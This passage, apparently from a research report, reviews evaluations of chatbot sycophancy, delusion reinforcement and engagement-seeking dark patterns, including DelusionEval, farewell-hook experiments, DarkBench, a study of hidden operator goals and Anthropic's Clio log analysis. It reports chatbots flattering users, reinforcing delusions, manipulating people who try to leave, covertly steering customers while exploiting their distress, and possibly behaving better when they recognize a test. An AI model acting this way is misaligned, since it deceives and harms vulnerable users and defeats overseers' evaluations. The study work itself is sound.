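*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead of simulated users. It takes 589 stretches of conversation from the chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The model being tested receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which a judge checks for particular behaviors. The test then moves on to the user's next real message. The users' messages are genuine, but they never respond to the tested model's replies. The conversations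 also contain another chatbot's earlier flattery, which the tested model may imitate. Simulated users avoid both problems, but their messages aren't genuine.

| Source of the replies | Delusion-related behavior | Relational behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |

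Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behavior, which includes expressing romantic feelings for the user, in 27.0 percent of cases, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2 percent of the cases that called for discouragement, compared with 25.0 percent in the original conversations.

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when it answered the same messages again, the rate of delusion-related behavior fell by 36 points, as the second row of the table shows. Moore and colleagues had expected this because they had picked conversations that went badly. About half of the apparent improvement from the original conversations to GPT-5.4 would therefore have appeared without a new model. The fair comparison is between GPT-4o's 50.3 percent when it answered again and GPT-5.4's 15.6 percent, still a large fall.

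OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, so even these scores, published in August 2026, describe models that it has already superseded.

### Checking the judges

Language models do most of the grading, and their errors can favor some chatbots over others. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate exchanges from their audit, producing 488 ratings. The automated judge's scores correlated with an individual clinician's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between two clinicians rating the same exchange was lower, at 0.41.

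If the clinicians' errors are independent of one another, the judge's correlation with their shared opinion is roughly

0.49 / √0.41 ≈ 0.77

The judge is therefore a decent substitute for a panel of clinicians, though a single rating of one reply is weak evidence. Averaging over 90 conversations per chatbot reduces random errors but not biases that clinicians and language models share. Both might mistake warmth for good support, for example.

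Claude models played the users and judged the replies in this audit, and a Claude model got the best score. To check for favoritism, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score nearly doubled to 1.9 (lower is better). The researchers considered the question settled because 1.9 is still better than GPT-5's 3.02, but that 3.02 came from the audit run with Claude models. Settling the question would require retesting all nine chatbots with GPT-5 in both roles. GPT-5.2 also scored the original conversations and largely agreed with the Claude judge (a correlation of 0.91). This offers some reassurance, although the correlation could stay high even if each judge slightly favored its own maker's models.

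Sycophancy is especially hard to grade. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026), which adapted Spiral-Bench, had two research assistants and GPT-5 grade every reply. The research assistants' scores correlated at 0.68 for referring the user to outside help but only 0.21 for sycophancy. Graders can easily check whether a reply includes a helpline number, but they differ over when encouragement becomes flattery. GPT-5 agreed with each research assistant about sycophancy more than the two agreed with each other, and the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

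### Developer interfaces and the chatbots people use

Most tests use software that sends text directly to the model through an application programming interface (API). This method is cheap and easy to automate, but almost nobody talks to a chatbot that way, and API scores do not reliably carry over to the app.

Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven models through the API and through the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites between March and May 2026. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the models scored 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites. The largest average gap was on the paired Reddit posts, where the models sided with both writers in 33 percent of pairs on the websites and 21 percent through the API.

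| Model | Sided with both writers, API | Sided with both writers, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13% | 21% |

GPT-5.3 Instant was the most sycophantic of the seven models through the API but the third least sycophantic as a chatbot, so the API results would have badly misled someone using them to choose a chatbot.

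Kirgis and colleagues found that a chatbot can behave better or worse in its app than through the API. They ran 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages on GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the ChatGPT app and through the API, for 56 conversations in all. Graders rated the strength of each instance of a behavior from 1 to 3. GPT-4o's harmful behaviors added up to 12.7 points per reply through the API but 7.4 in the app, where it also referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 was slightly worse in the app (2.3) than through the API (2.0). No fixed correction can convert API scores into app scores if the direction of the gap varies.

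The app adds to the model, among other things, a system prompt, filters that may block or alter replies, and ChatGPT's router, which can pass a sensitive conversation to a different model. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the system prompts to their API requests, but this barely changed the average size of the gap, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling settings did not narrow the gap either. They could not confirm that the website and the API were running the same model, so a difference in models may explain some of the gap.

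Both studies excluded memory so that one conversation could not affect the next. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out a feature that may matter a great deal. When someone who has spent weeks developing a theory of the universe with ChatGPT opens a new chat, memory can carry over some of that history. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory contributes to delusion reinforcement. A tester could check this by building up several weeks of staged history on some accounts, then sending the same prompts from those accounts and from new ones.

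Silent updates can also make a score out of date while the model's name stays the same. The API name that Kirgis and colleagues used for GPT-5 points to whichever version ChatGPT is currently running. When Paech tested it in mid-August 2025, harmful behaviors outweighed protective ones about ten to one. In early October the ratio was roughly reversed, possibly because OpenAI updated GPT-5 that autumn to respond better to distressed users. A dated score is still good evidence about the model on that date, and comparing these two scores revealed the change, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that such changes make benchmarking "practically for naught".

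### ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's test of parental alerts was part of a larger assessment, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Between July and September, the Institute also examined ChatGPT's replies. Its testers used the real product with memory on and sent the same prompts before and after OpenAI introduced its teen mode on August 18. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in all. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource.

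After the launch, ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to involve a trusted adult in 94 percent of those 201 cases, up from 87 percent. But it named a crisis hotline in only 23 percent, down from 33 percent. On 168 prompts about friendship, romance and similar subjects, most replies changed little. ChatGPT replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" both before and after the launch when a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much.

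The largest change was in follow-up questions. The share of replies to the crisis prompts that contained a question fell from nearly all before the launch to 13 percent afterward, and the share that ended with one fell from 28 percent to 2 percent. But many of the lost questions had been safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint, and ChatGPT still invited users to continue with lines like "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." A tester who counted questions as a sign of engagement-seeking would therefore have overstated the improvement.

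The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen mode may not have caused these differences. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have helped separate the two explanations. The Institute also did not measure how well its graders agreed. OpenAI's objection about the timing of parental controls matters more for the alerts than for the wording of replies.

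OpenAI helps fund Common Sense Media, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The Institute states in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it has complete editorial independence, and its verdict, "Unacceptable Risk", does not favor OpenAI.

ChatGPT also asked for feedback deep into a conversation in which a tester posed as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. It told the user they were giving feedback on a new version and asked which of two replies they preferred. An API test would have missed this request, which appeared because the tester was using the real product. OpenAI was therefore still collecting users' preferences between replies, the kind of data it had used to train GPT-4o, even in a conversation like this one. The test could not show whether OpenAI used that answer in training or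 in a launch decision.

### Short, recognizable and public tests

Twenty turns is a short conversation for someone with a delusion. One of Kirgis and colleagues' assistants noted that GPT-4o calmed the user down for several turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh, so a five-turn test would have missed the escalation. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which chatbots gave appropriate, apparently scripted answers in brief exchanges about mental health but did much worse in longer ones.

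Moore and colleagues measured the effect of conversation length by adding earlier messages from the same real conversation. With 350 more messages, the share of responses that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Part of the effect might come from the model copying earlier delusional replies, but after the researchers allowed for this, every 100 extra messages still raised GPT-5.4's delusion-related behavior by about four points. Even the longer test covers only a single conversation rather than months of them.

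A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case of a chatbot noticing that it was in an audit, but they could detect only suspicions that a chatbot put into words. The clinicians thought only 1 percent of the exchanges were clearly artificial. The simulated users in Spiral-Bench always write in lowercase and never end the conversation, which could help a model recognize the test. A better check would be to ask a model to sort a mixture of real and simulated conversations. If it could do no better than chance, it would be unlikely to treat the two differently.

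Developers can also train their models on published tests, either deliberately or because the tests ended up in data from the web. Kirgis and colleagues published their simulated user's instructions and opening messages, and Moore and colleagues released their conversations with identifying details removed. Testers could publish half of their cases, so that other researchers can repeat the work, and keep the rest secret. If a model reinforced delusions in 10 percent of the public cases and 25 percent of equally difficult hidden ones, it had probably learned the test. Simulated users also offer some protection, because they write new messages each time.

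### From a sycophancy score to the developer's aims

Even if a chatbot failed a long, realistic and secret test of sycophancy, that would be weak evidence that its developer optimized for engagement, because training on human ratings can produce flattery even when it doesn't measure how much people use the chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of models trained for engagement would fail the test, compared with 50 percent of models trained only on ratings. Someone who began with even odds should raise the probability of engagement training to 58 percent after a failure and lower it to 38 percent after a pass.

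In Moore and colleagues' test, delusion-related behavior rose from 32 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to about 50 percent for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between replies. But GPT-4.1 scored about as badly, even though OpenAI first released it only to developers. The two models may have shared training data or methods, or the rise may have had another cause, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

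A pass is also compatible with engagement optimization. A developer could add a penalty to the earlier reward formula:

r = q + w · e − v · s

where s is a sycophancy score and v is the weight on it. With a large v, the model learns not to flatter. If w is above zero, it still learns whatever else brings people back, such as recalling personal details or ending replies with an offer. OpenAI has disclosed that it used sycophancy scores as a reward when training GPT-5, so something like v was above zero. It has not published w. Nor would a sycophancy test reveal a return rate used as a launch criterion.

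Spiral-Bench and its adaptation also cannot show whether flattery keeps people talking, because the simulated user is not allowed to end the conversation. A simulated user that could leave would be more informative, provided that researchers had first checked its decisions against those of real people.

In 2025, Common Sense Media inferred developers' aims from their chatbots' behavior when it wrote that chatbots are "built for engagement" and pointed to the follow-up questions at the end of their replies. It had also said in an earlier test that ChatGPT "is designed to keep conversations going". When the questions disappeared from the teen version of ChatGPT, the average length of replies also fell by about half, so OpenAI may simply have asked for shorter replies. Common Sense Media's reasoning would instead imply that OpenAI had stopped building ChatGPT for engagement.

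Outside tests are better at checking narrower claims. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and Kirgis and colleagues confirmed this in the app without the company's help. Sycophancy fell from 1.66 to 0.78 points per reply, and delusion reinforcement fell from 3.57 to 1.06. The same figures show that GPT-5 still flattered users in most conversations, which was not obvious from the percentage reductions OpenAI reported.

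### Testing at every product change

Repeating a test over time can show when the score changed. Researchers could send the same prompts to the real apps every week, from several accounts on each tier, and again whenever a developer announces a new model, edits a system prompt or changes how it makes money. They need several accounts because a company may be running an A/B test that gives users different versions.

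OpenAI's January 2026 plan put ads on ChatGPT's free and Go tiers but not on Plus, so testers could compare how scores changed on each tier after ads arrived. A difference between tiers at one moment would say little about the effect of ads, because the tiers may use different models. Suppose the rate of siding with both writers was 25 percent on both the free tier and Plus before ads arrived, and afterward rose to 32 percent on the free tier and 26 percent on Plus. A general change to ChatGPT would not easily explain the free tier's extra six-point rise. A cheaper model introduced on the free tier at the same time might, so testers would need to see the pattern more than once.

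This would not require large resources. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 25 to 30 percent takes about 1,250 pairs of posts before the change and as many after it. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours. At that pace, the 2,500 prompts in each round would take about 50 hours. The larger obstacle may be legal, since companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of their websites, even for research.

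Testers should also keep every reply. Developers retire models, including those used as judges, and a new judge may grade more strictly than the old one. With the original replies saved, researchers can run the new judge on both old and new conversations to see whether the chatbot changed or only the grading did.

A weekly test could have missed the short-lived April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but a daily one would probably have caught the jump in flattery and dated it. A regulator or journalist who knows the day a chatbot changed can ask the developer what it launched that day, which test results it had seen and why it went ahead.

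## Dark patterns in chatbot conversations

Sycophancy has many causes besides engagement optimization, so some researchers have looked for behavior whose only apparent purpose is to prolong a conversation, such as a chatbot protesting when its user says goodbye. This is a dark pattern, a design or conversational move that steers people against their own intentions. Companion apps do it often, and experiments show that it prolongs conversations. It is much less certain evidence of how a developer trained a chatbot, because the habit could also come from human conversation or from the character the chatbot is playing.

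### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checks whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewell phrases appeared in 23 percent of a sample of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell.

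The researchers then tested six companion apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot. The researchers followed these with a farewell picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They ran 200 conversations per app. The paper's abstract calls the results 1,200 "real farewells", but the user was simulated and the farewells were scripted.

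Two of the paper's authors sorted the manipulative replies into six categories. A chatbot might complain that the user was leaving too soon, imply that leaving would hurt it, press the user with questions, hint at something the user would miss, act as if the user needed permission to leave, or carry on as though the user had not said goodbye. Such replies made up 59 percent of the total on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI, 13.5 percent on Chai and none on Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is an average that excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31 percent.

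Chai's developer, Chai Research, has openly rewarded longer conversations, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that produced such replies. The company may have changed its methods since describing them in 2023. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers tested Chai and Flourish, the two apps with the lowest rates, through APIs, and a chatbot can behave differently through an API than in its app.

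De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's clean record as evidence that a developer's intentions influence how its app behaves. They may be right, but Flourish also lacks the huge casts of characters that most of the other apps offer, and one app isn't enough to tell which difference mattered. The researchers also classified only replies to farewells, so their audit can't distinguish a character that pleads for attention in every message from one that starts pleading when the user tries to leave.

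### What kept people talking

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies that the researchers had found in the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated their intention to stop using an app that sent it.

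| Reply to the goodbye | Found in this share of the apps' manipulative replies | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
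| Claim that leaving would hurt | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." A follow-up experiment found that it made people more curious than a neutral goodbye did, but did not make them expect to enjoy continuing more. The reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The more forceful replies made people angry, which led them to write more but did not explain how long they stayed. In about three quarters of 250 conversations in which the person had written back after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

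These results suggest what engagement optimization would produce. A company that kept whichever replies held people longest would end up with a chatbot that often hinted at unfinished business. So would a company that selected for return rates, if people's stated intentions are any guide, because these hints did not make people more inclined to quit, whereas pleading and attempts to restrain them did. Yet such hints appeared in only 15.5 percent of the apps' manipulative replies, well behind complaints that the user was leaving too soon. The apps' mix of replies therefore doesn't look efficiently optimized for engagement. The companies could still be optimizing inefficiently, or regular users of companion apps may respond differently from paid participants who had used the chatbot for 15 minutes.

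De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from training, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning. Logs of real conversations can't establish the cause either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, but people who are already attached to a chatbot may both invite romance and talk longer.

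### DarkBench and requests for friendship

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models with 660 prompts covering six dark patterns. The "user retention" category tests whether a chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. It does not measure whether people come back. Other language models judged the replies and agreed with human raters on this category 81 to 88 percent of the time.

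On average, the 14 models showed this behavior in 77 percent of their replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 41 percent, and Llama 3 70B the highest, at 97 percent. GPT-4o's rate was 84 percent.

The prompts partly explain the high rates. In one, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to says they could use a friend and asks the chatbot to chat for a while. A warm answer gives this user what they asked for, so it doesn't steer them against their intentions unless the chatbot pretends to be something it isn't. Kran and colleagues call the prompts adversarial and say they expected them to elicit dark patterns. Each test consists of one message and one reply, so it can't show whether anyone stays longer or returns.

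The scores are also a poor guide to developers' motives. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 93 percent, although its developer earns nothing when someone spends longer talking to a downloaded copy. Kran and colleagues suggest that the rates may reflect each company's values, since models from the same developer had similar averages across all six patterns. But Anthropic's four models ranged from 41 to 84 percent on user retention.

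All 14 models are now old, and nobody appears to have published DarkBench scores for current ones. *AI Watchdog* (August 2026), a paper on tools that help users spot manipulative replies, still cites the original results. It also mentions a newer test, ImpactBench, which simulates longer conversations and measures both the chatbot's replies and the outcomes for the user.

### Closing questions and teasers

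Assistants often end an answer with a question or an offer. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) sorted the questions in four public collections of conversations by purpose. Some asked for details the chatbot needed, and others, such as "Would you like me to continue?", just kept the conversation going. Between 17 and 28 percent of the questions invited the user to think further, for instance by examining an assumption or considering another explanation.

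Users tended to write longer replies to these thought-provoking questions than to other kinds. The difference was largest in the WildChat collection, at about 11 words. The questions may not have caused the longer replies, but the result shows why a count of closing questions is a poor sign of engagement optimization. If useful questions also draw people in, rewarding helpfulness and rewarding engagement could both produce a chatbot that asks them.

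A teaser is more suspicious than a question because it withholds information. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model and, in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), promised better conversational flow and fewer "unnecessary dead ends". Four days later, Reddit users were sharing examples of ChatGPT's teasers, according to MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*. One answer about a haircut ended by hinting at a "very specific mistake" that stylists make with it. The hint works much like "before you go", the reply that kept people longest in the farewell experiment. Later that month, OpenAI said it was changing the model to use fewer phrases such as "you'll never believe", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups*.

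A model might learn to leave every answer slightly unfinished because it was trained to avoid dead ends or because it was selected for how often users return. OpenAI's correction doesn't show which happened. Some users said the teasers had made them stop using ChatGPT, so even a company that cared only about retention would have had a reason to remove them.

### Inferring a policy from conversations

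Researchers can estimate what reward would explain a chatbot's overall behavior, instead of looking for one telltale phrase. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) applied this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, to about 47,000 turns of conversation from GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika.

The team sorted users' messages into five states, such as distress or a request for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven actions, such as giving advice or asking a follow-up question. The method assumes that a chatbot chooses action a in state s with probability

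π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

where Q is the total reward that the action is expected to bring, now and later in the conversation. It then searches for the rewards that best explain the recorded replies. If asking a question has a Q one unit higher than giving advice, the chatbot should ask about 2.7 times as often as it advises.

When users were distressed, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika tended to ask follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant pattern, probably because the data mixed conversations with many characters. Over four weeks of conversations with the same people, the probability that GPT-4.1 would ask a follow-up question when users described inner distress fell by about eight percentage points a week.

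Chu and colleagues see this decline as a failure of "engagement", by which they mean attention to the user's problem rather than amount of use. They want developers to train chatbots to keep asking vulnerable users questions. An auditor who treated every follow-up question as a tactic to prolong the conversation would reach the opposite conclusion about the same conversations.

They also state that their method cannot recover a platform's training objective. Suppose one developer rewards replies that keep users writing and another rewards replies that counselors approve of, but both chatbots ask distressed users a question 60 percent of the time. If the rest of their conversations also look alike, the method will infer the same reward for both. The inferred reward reflects the combined effect of the model, its system prompt and its safety filters. On conversations set aside for testing, the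 method predicted replies about as well overall as a simple count of how often each action followed each state, although it did better where data were scarce.

### Detecting a hidden instruction

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether someone who sees only a conversation can tell that a chatbot has a hidden goal. The goals came from the operator, the business that puts a chatbot on its website and writes its system prompt. For each of 540 everyday decisions, the researchers asked a model 20 times which of two options it would recommend, then instructed it to promote the other one. In one example, a model that had always recommended a $420 airline refund switched to a $150 travel voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as a reason.

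Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the operator's option. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most about 2 percent of replies. To see whether the models targeted vulnerable customers, the researchers paired each message that disclosed a problem, such as being very short of money, with one that stated the opposite. Twelve models used customers' distress or money troubles to push the operator's goal.

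The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish these goal-driven recommendations from those made without a goal. Given one of each, the classifiers ranked the goal-driven reply as more suspicious about 95 percent of the time when the operator's instruction did not tell the model to hide the goal (chance would be 50 percent). When the instruction told the model to hide the goal and sound neutral, the figure fell to 61 percent for models whose replies were in the training data and 53 percent for other models. Two people who judged 50 of the hidden cases were right 56 and 66 percent of the time. Other classifiers could still recognize replies that exploited the customer's situation, but exploitation alone was not enough to tell whether an instruction had caused it.

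Adding hidden goals to the training examples raised the result for new models from 53 to 84 percent, so such goals leave traces that a classifier can learn. But a goal acquired in training is harder to study than one in a system prompt. Jiang and colleagues could compare the same model with and without an instruction, but outsiders can't remove an engagement reward from a finished commercial model. They would have to train a classifier on positive controls and hope that it also worked on a commercial model trained with other methods.

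### How much a farewell hook proves

If farewell hooks appeared in 40 percent of systems trained for engagement and in 10 percent of other systems, seeing a hook would multiply the odds that a system was trained for engagement by 4 (0.40 / 0.10). Someone who started with even odds would then have odds of four to one, or a probability of 80 percent.

Nobody has measured either rate, and other plausible values give very different answers:

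| Engagement-trained systems with hooks | Other systems with hooks | Probability of engagement training after seeing a hook |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 80% |
| 40% | 30% | 57% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% |

In the last row, a hook is evidence against engagement training. This is plausible because training on heart reactions made Meta's models more likely to say goodbye, so some rewards linked to retention could make hooks rarer. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original rates, someone who began at 10 percent would reach only 31 percent.

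Seeing more hooks from the same chatbot adds little evidence, because a chatbot that tends to use them, for whatever reason, will do so repeatedly. Ten hooks would bring the odds to more than a million to one if each counted as independent evidence. The rates in the example describe systems, so researchers would have to measure them across many systems and know how each was trained. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 32 systems of each kind to distinguish a rate of 40 percent from one of 10 percent, whereas the farewell study covered six apps.

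### Testing the innocent explanations

Chatbots learn from human writing, and people often protest a little when someone leaves. "You're leaving already?" is also what a polite host might ask. Researchers could estimate how much of the habit is ordinary manners by counting closing offers in replies written by people with nothing to gain from a longer chat. OASST1, one of the collections that Borah and colleagues used, contains replies that people wrote while playing the assistant. If these writers ended as many answers with an offer as chatbots do, the habit could be explained without a commercial motive.

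Role-play could account for the most alarming replies. De Freitas and colleagues talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. A character written as a jealous lover may grab the user's arm because that fits the role. A tester could give the same character description to an app and to an open model with no engagement training, then say goodbye to both. If both tried to keep the user from leaving equally often, the role would be enough to explain the replies. The platform might still be optimizing for engagement by promoting the characters with the longest conversations.

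Testers could check whether a chatbot's follow-up offers are useful by accepting them and asking independent raters whether the extra material belonged in the first answer. For example, a warning about a mistake that ruins a haircut should have been in the first answer, but turning a recipe into a shopping list is a new service that many people would welcome.

Testers could also use matched controls, as Jiang and colleagues did, and send each chatbot pairs of messages that differ only in whether the user is leaving. Suppose an app uses hooks in 45 percent of its replies to goodbyes and 15 percent of its replies to ordinary messages, while an open model playing the same character does so in 20 and 10 percent. The app's rate rises by 30 points at a goodbye and the open model's by 10. The character and the polite habits the open model had learned would not easily explain the 20-point difference,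 but an instruction in the app's system prompt or training on user approval might. To isolate the effect of an engagement reward, someone would have to compare two copies of the app's model that differed only in that reward, and only the developer can make those.

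## Privacy-preserving analysis of conversation logs

Developers store real conversations, so they can learn how often their chatbots flatter people or protest at goodbyes without simulating users. Outsiders can't read these logs, and most users would not want them to. Anthropic studies its own logs with a system in which language models read the conversations and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them. The same method could be used to answer outsiders' questions about a chatbot's behavior. How far outsiders could rely on the answers depends on who picks the conversations, words the questions and decides what to publish.

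### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Ordinary code records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
2. The system converts each written answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts the conversations into groups.
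3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

If someone asks Claude whether to text a former partner, an analyst might see only that users sought advice about past relationships in several hundred conversations. In 2024, analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

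To test accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects. Clio matched 94 percent of them to the right subject, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84 percent on artificial conversations about harmful subjects. These figures measure only how well Clio identifies what people talked about. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for questions about the model's behavior or the user's emotions, which matter most for engagement but which the original tests did not validate.

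The privacy results came from 5,000 real conversations. About 10 percent contained information that could identify a person or a small group of people. After the first step the figure was about 1.5 percent, and none of the final group descriptions contained such information. A language model made these judgments too, and it had been right on 98 percent of 1,237 test examples.

When Anthropic investigates abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. Users' privacy therefore depends on the company's rules as well as on the software.

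Tamkin and colleagues also concede that Clio can't prove that a behavior is absent. If a model habitually ended its answers with a teaser, the examples would be scattered across conversations about recipes, code and haircuts. Sorting by subject would probably miss the pattern, so an analyst would have to ask about teasers directly.

### Emotional use and disempowerment

Anthropic has used Clio for two studies that bear on engagement. The first, in 2025, looked for what Anthropic called affective conversations, in which people talk to Claude out of emotional or psychological need. These include interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Anthropic drew a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations on its Free and Pro plans, beginning on April 6. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* reports that 2.9 percent, or roughly 130,000, were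 affective, and that companionship and roleplay combined made up less than 0.5 percent.

The study did not examine extreme patterns of use or whether Claude reinforced delusions. Its headline figure could not reveal extreme use either, because it counts each conversation once, regardless of length.

The figure also depends heavily on the definition. In 2026 Anthropic analyzed another million conversations and found that about 6 percent sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* Health and careers accounted for more than half of the advice, and someone can ask whether to take a job without any emotional need, so the higher figure doesn't mean that emotional use had doubled.

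The second study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covered 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. It defined a conversation as disempowering if it left the user with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or acting against their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

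| Kind of distortion | What counted as severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to Claude | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Claude most often distorted beliefs by flattering users and agreeing with what they already thought.

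These rates are approximate, as the researchers stress. A smaller model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and in tests it wrongly discarded slightly more than a tenth of those with moderate or severe signs. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations on a four-level scale. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but random guesses would do so 50 to 75 percent of the time, and rating every severe case as moderate would still count as within one level. The study also treated each conversation separately, so it could not track a user across conversations.

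Sharma and colleagues' most relevant finding for engagement is that, in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage AI behavior that creates this potential, but they did not report whether it also made users more likely to return.

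The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose during 2025, especially after May, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise was gradual, however, and may reflect a change in who left ratings, so the logs alone were not enough to determine whether the new models caused it.

### What outsiders must take on trust

OpenAI took similar precautions in its September 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT (Chatterji et al.). Software removed personal details from messages and language models classified the messages, so the researchers did not read them. To compare use across occupations and levels of education, the researchers worked in a data clean room, a restricted computing environment where they could analyze combined records but not export individual ones. They received results only for groups of at least 100 users.

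A clean room controls what data leaves it, but readers of the OpenAI study still have to trust the company about what data went in. The same is true of Anthropic's studies.

The sampling method alone can change a result considerably. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's replies and then looked up the conversations they came from, which favors long conversations. If 1 percent of conversations have 100 replies and the rest have five, the long ones contain about 17 percent of all replies. A report on "a random sample" could therefore describe very different populations depending on the method. Anthropic discloses which method it used for each result, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

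Outsiders also can't see which conversations are missing from the data. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated ones to study trends. They also screened out conversations in which users had malicious aims.

Outsiders can more easily inspect the wording of the classifier prompts. Sharma and colleagues published theirs, and other developers could run them on their own logs. But an outsider who has the prompts and not the conversations can't tell how often the model misapplied them, or what else a company measured and chose not to publish.

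### Questions written by outsiders

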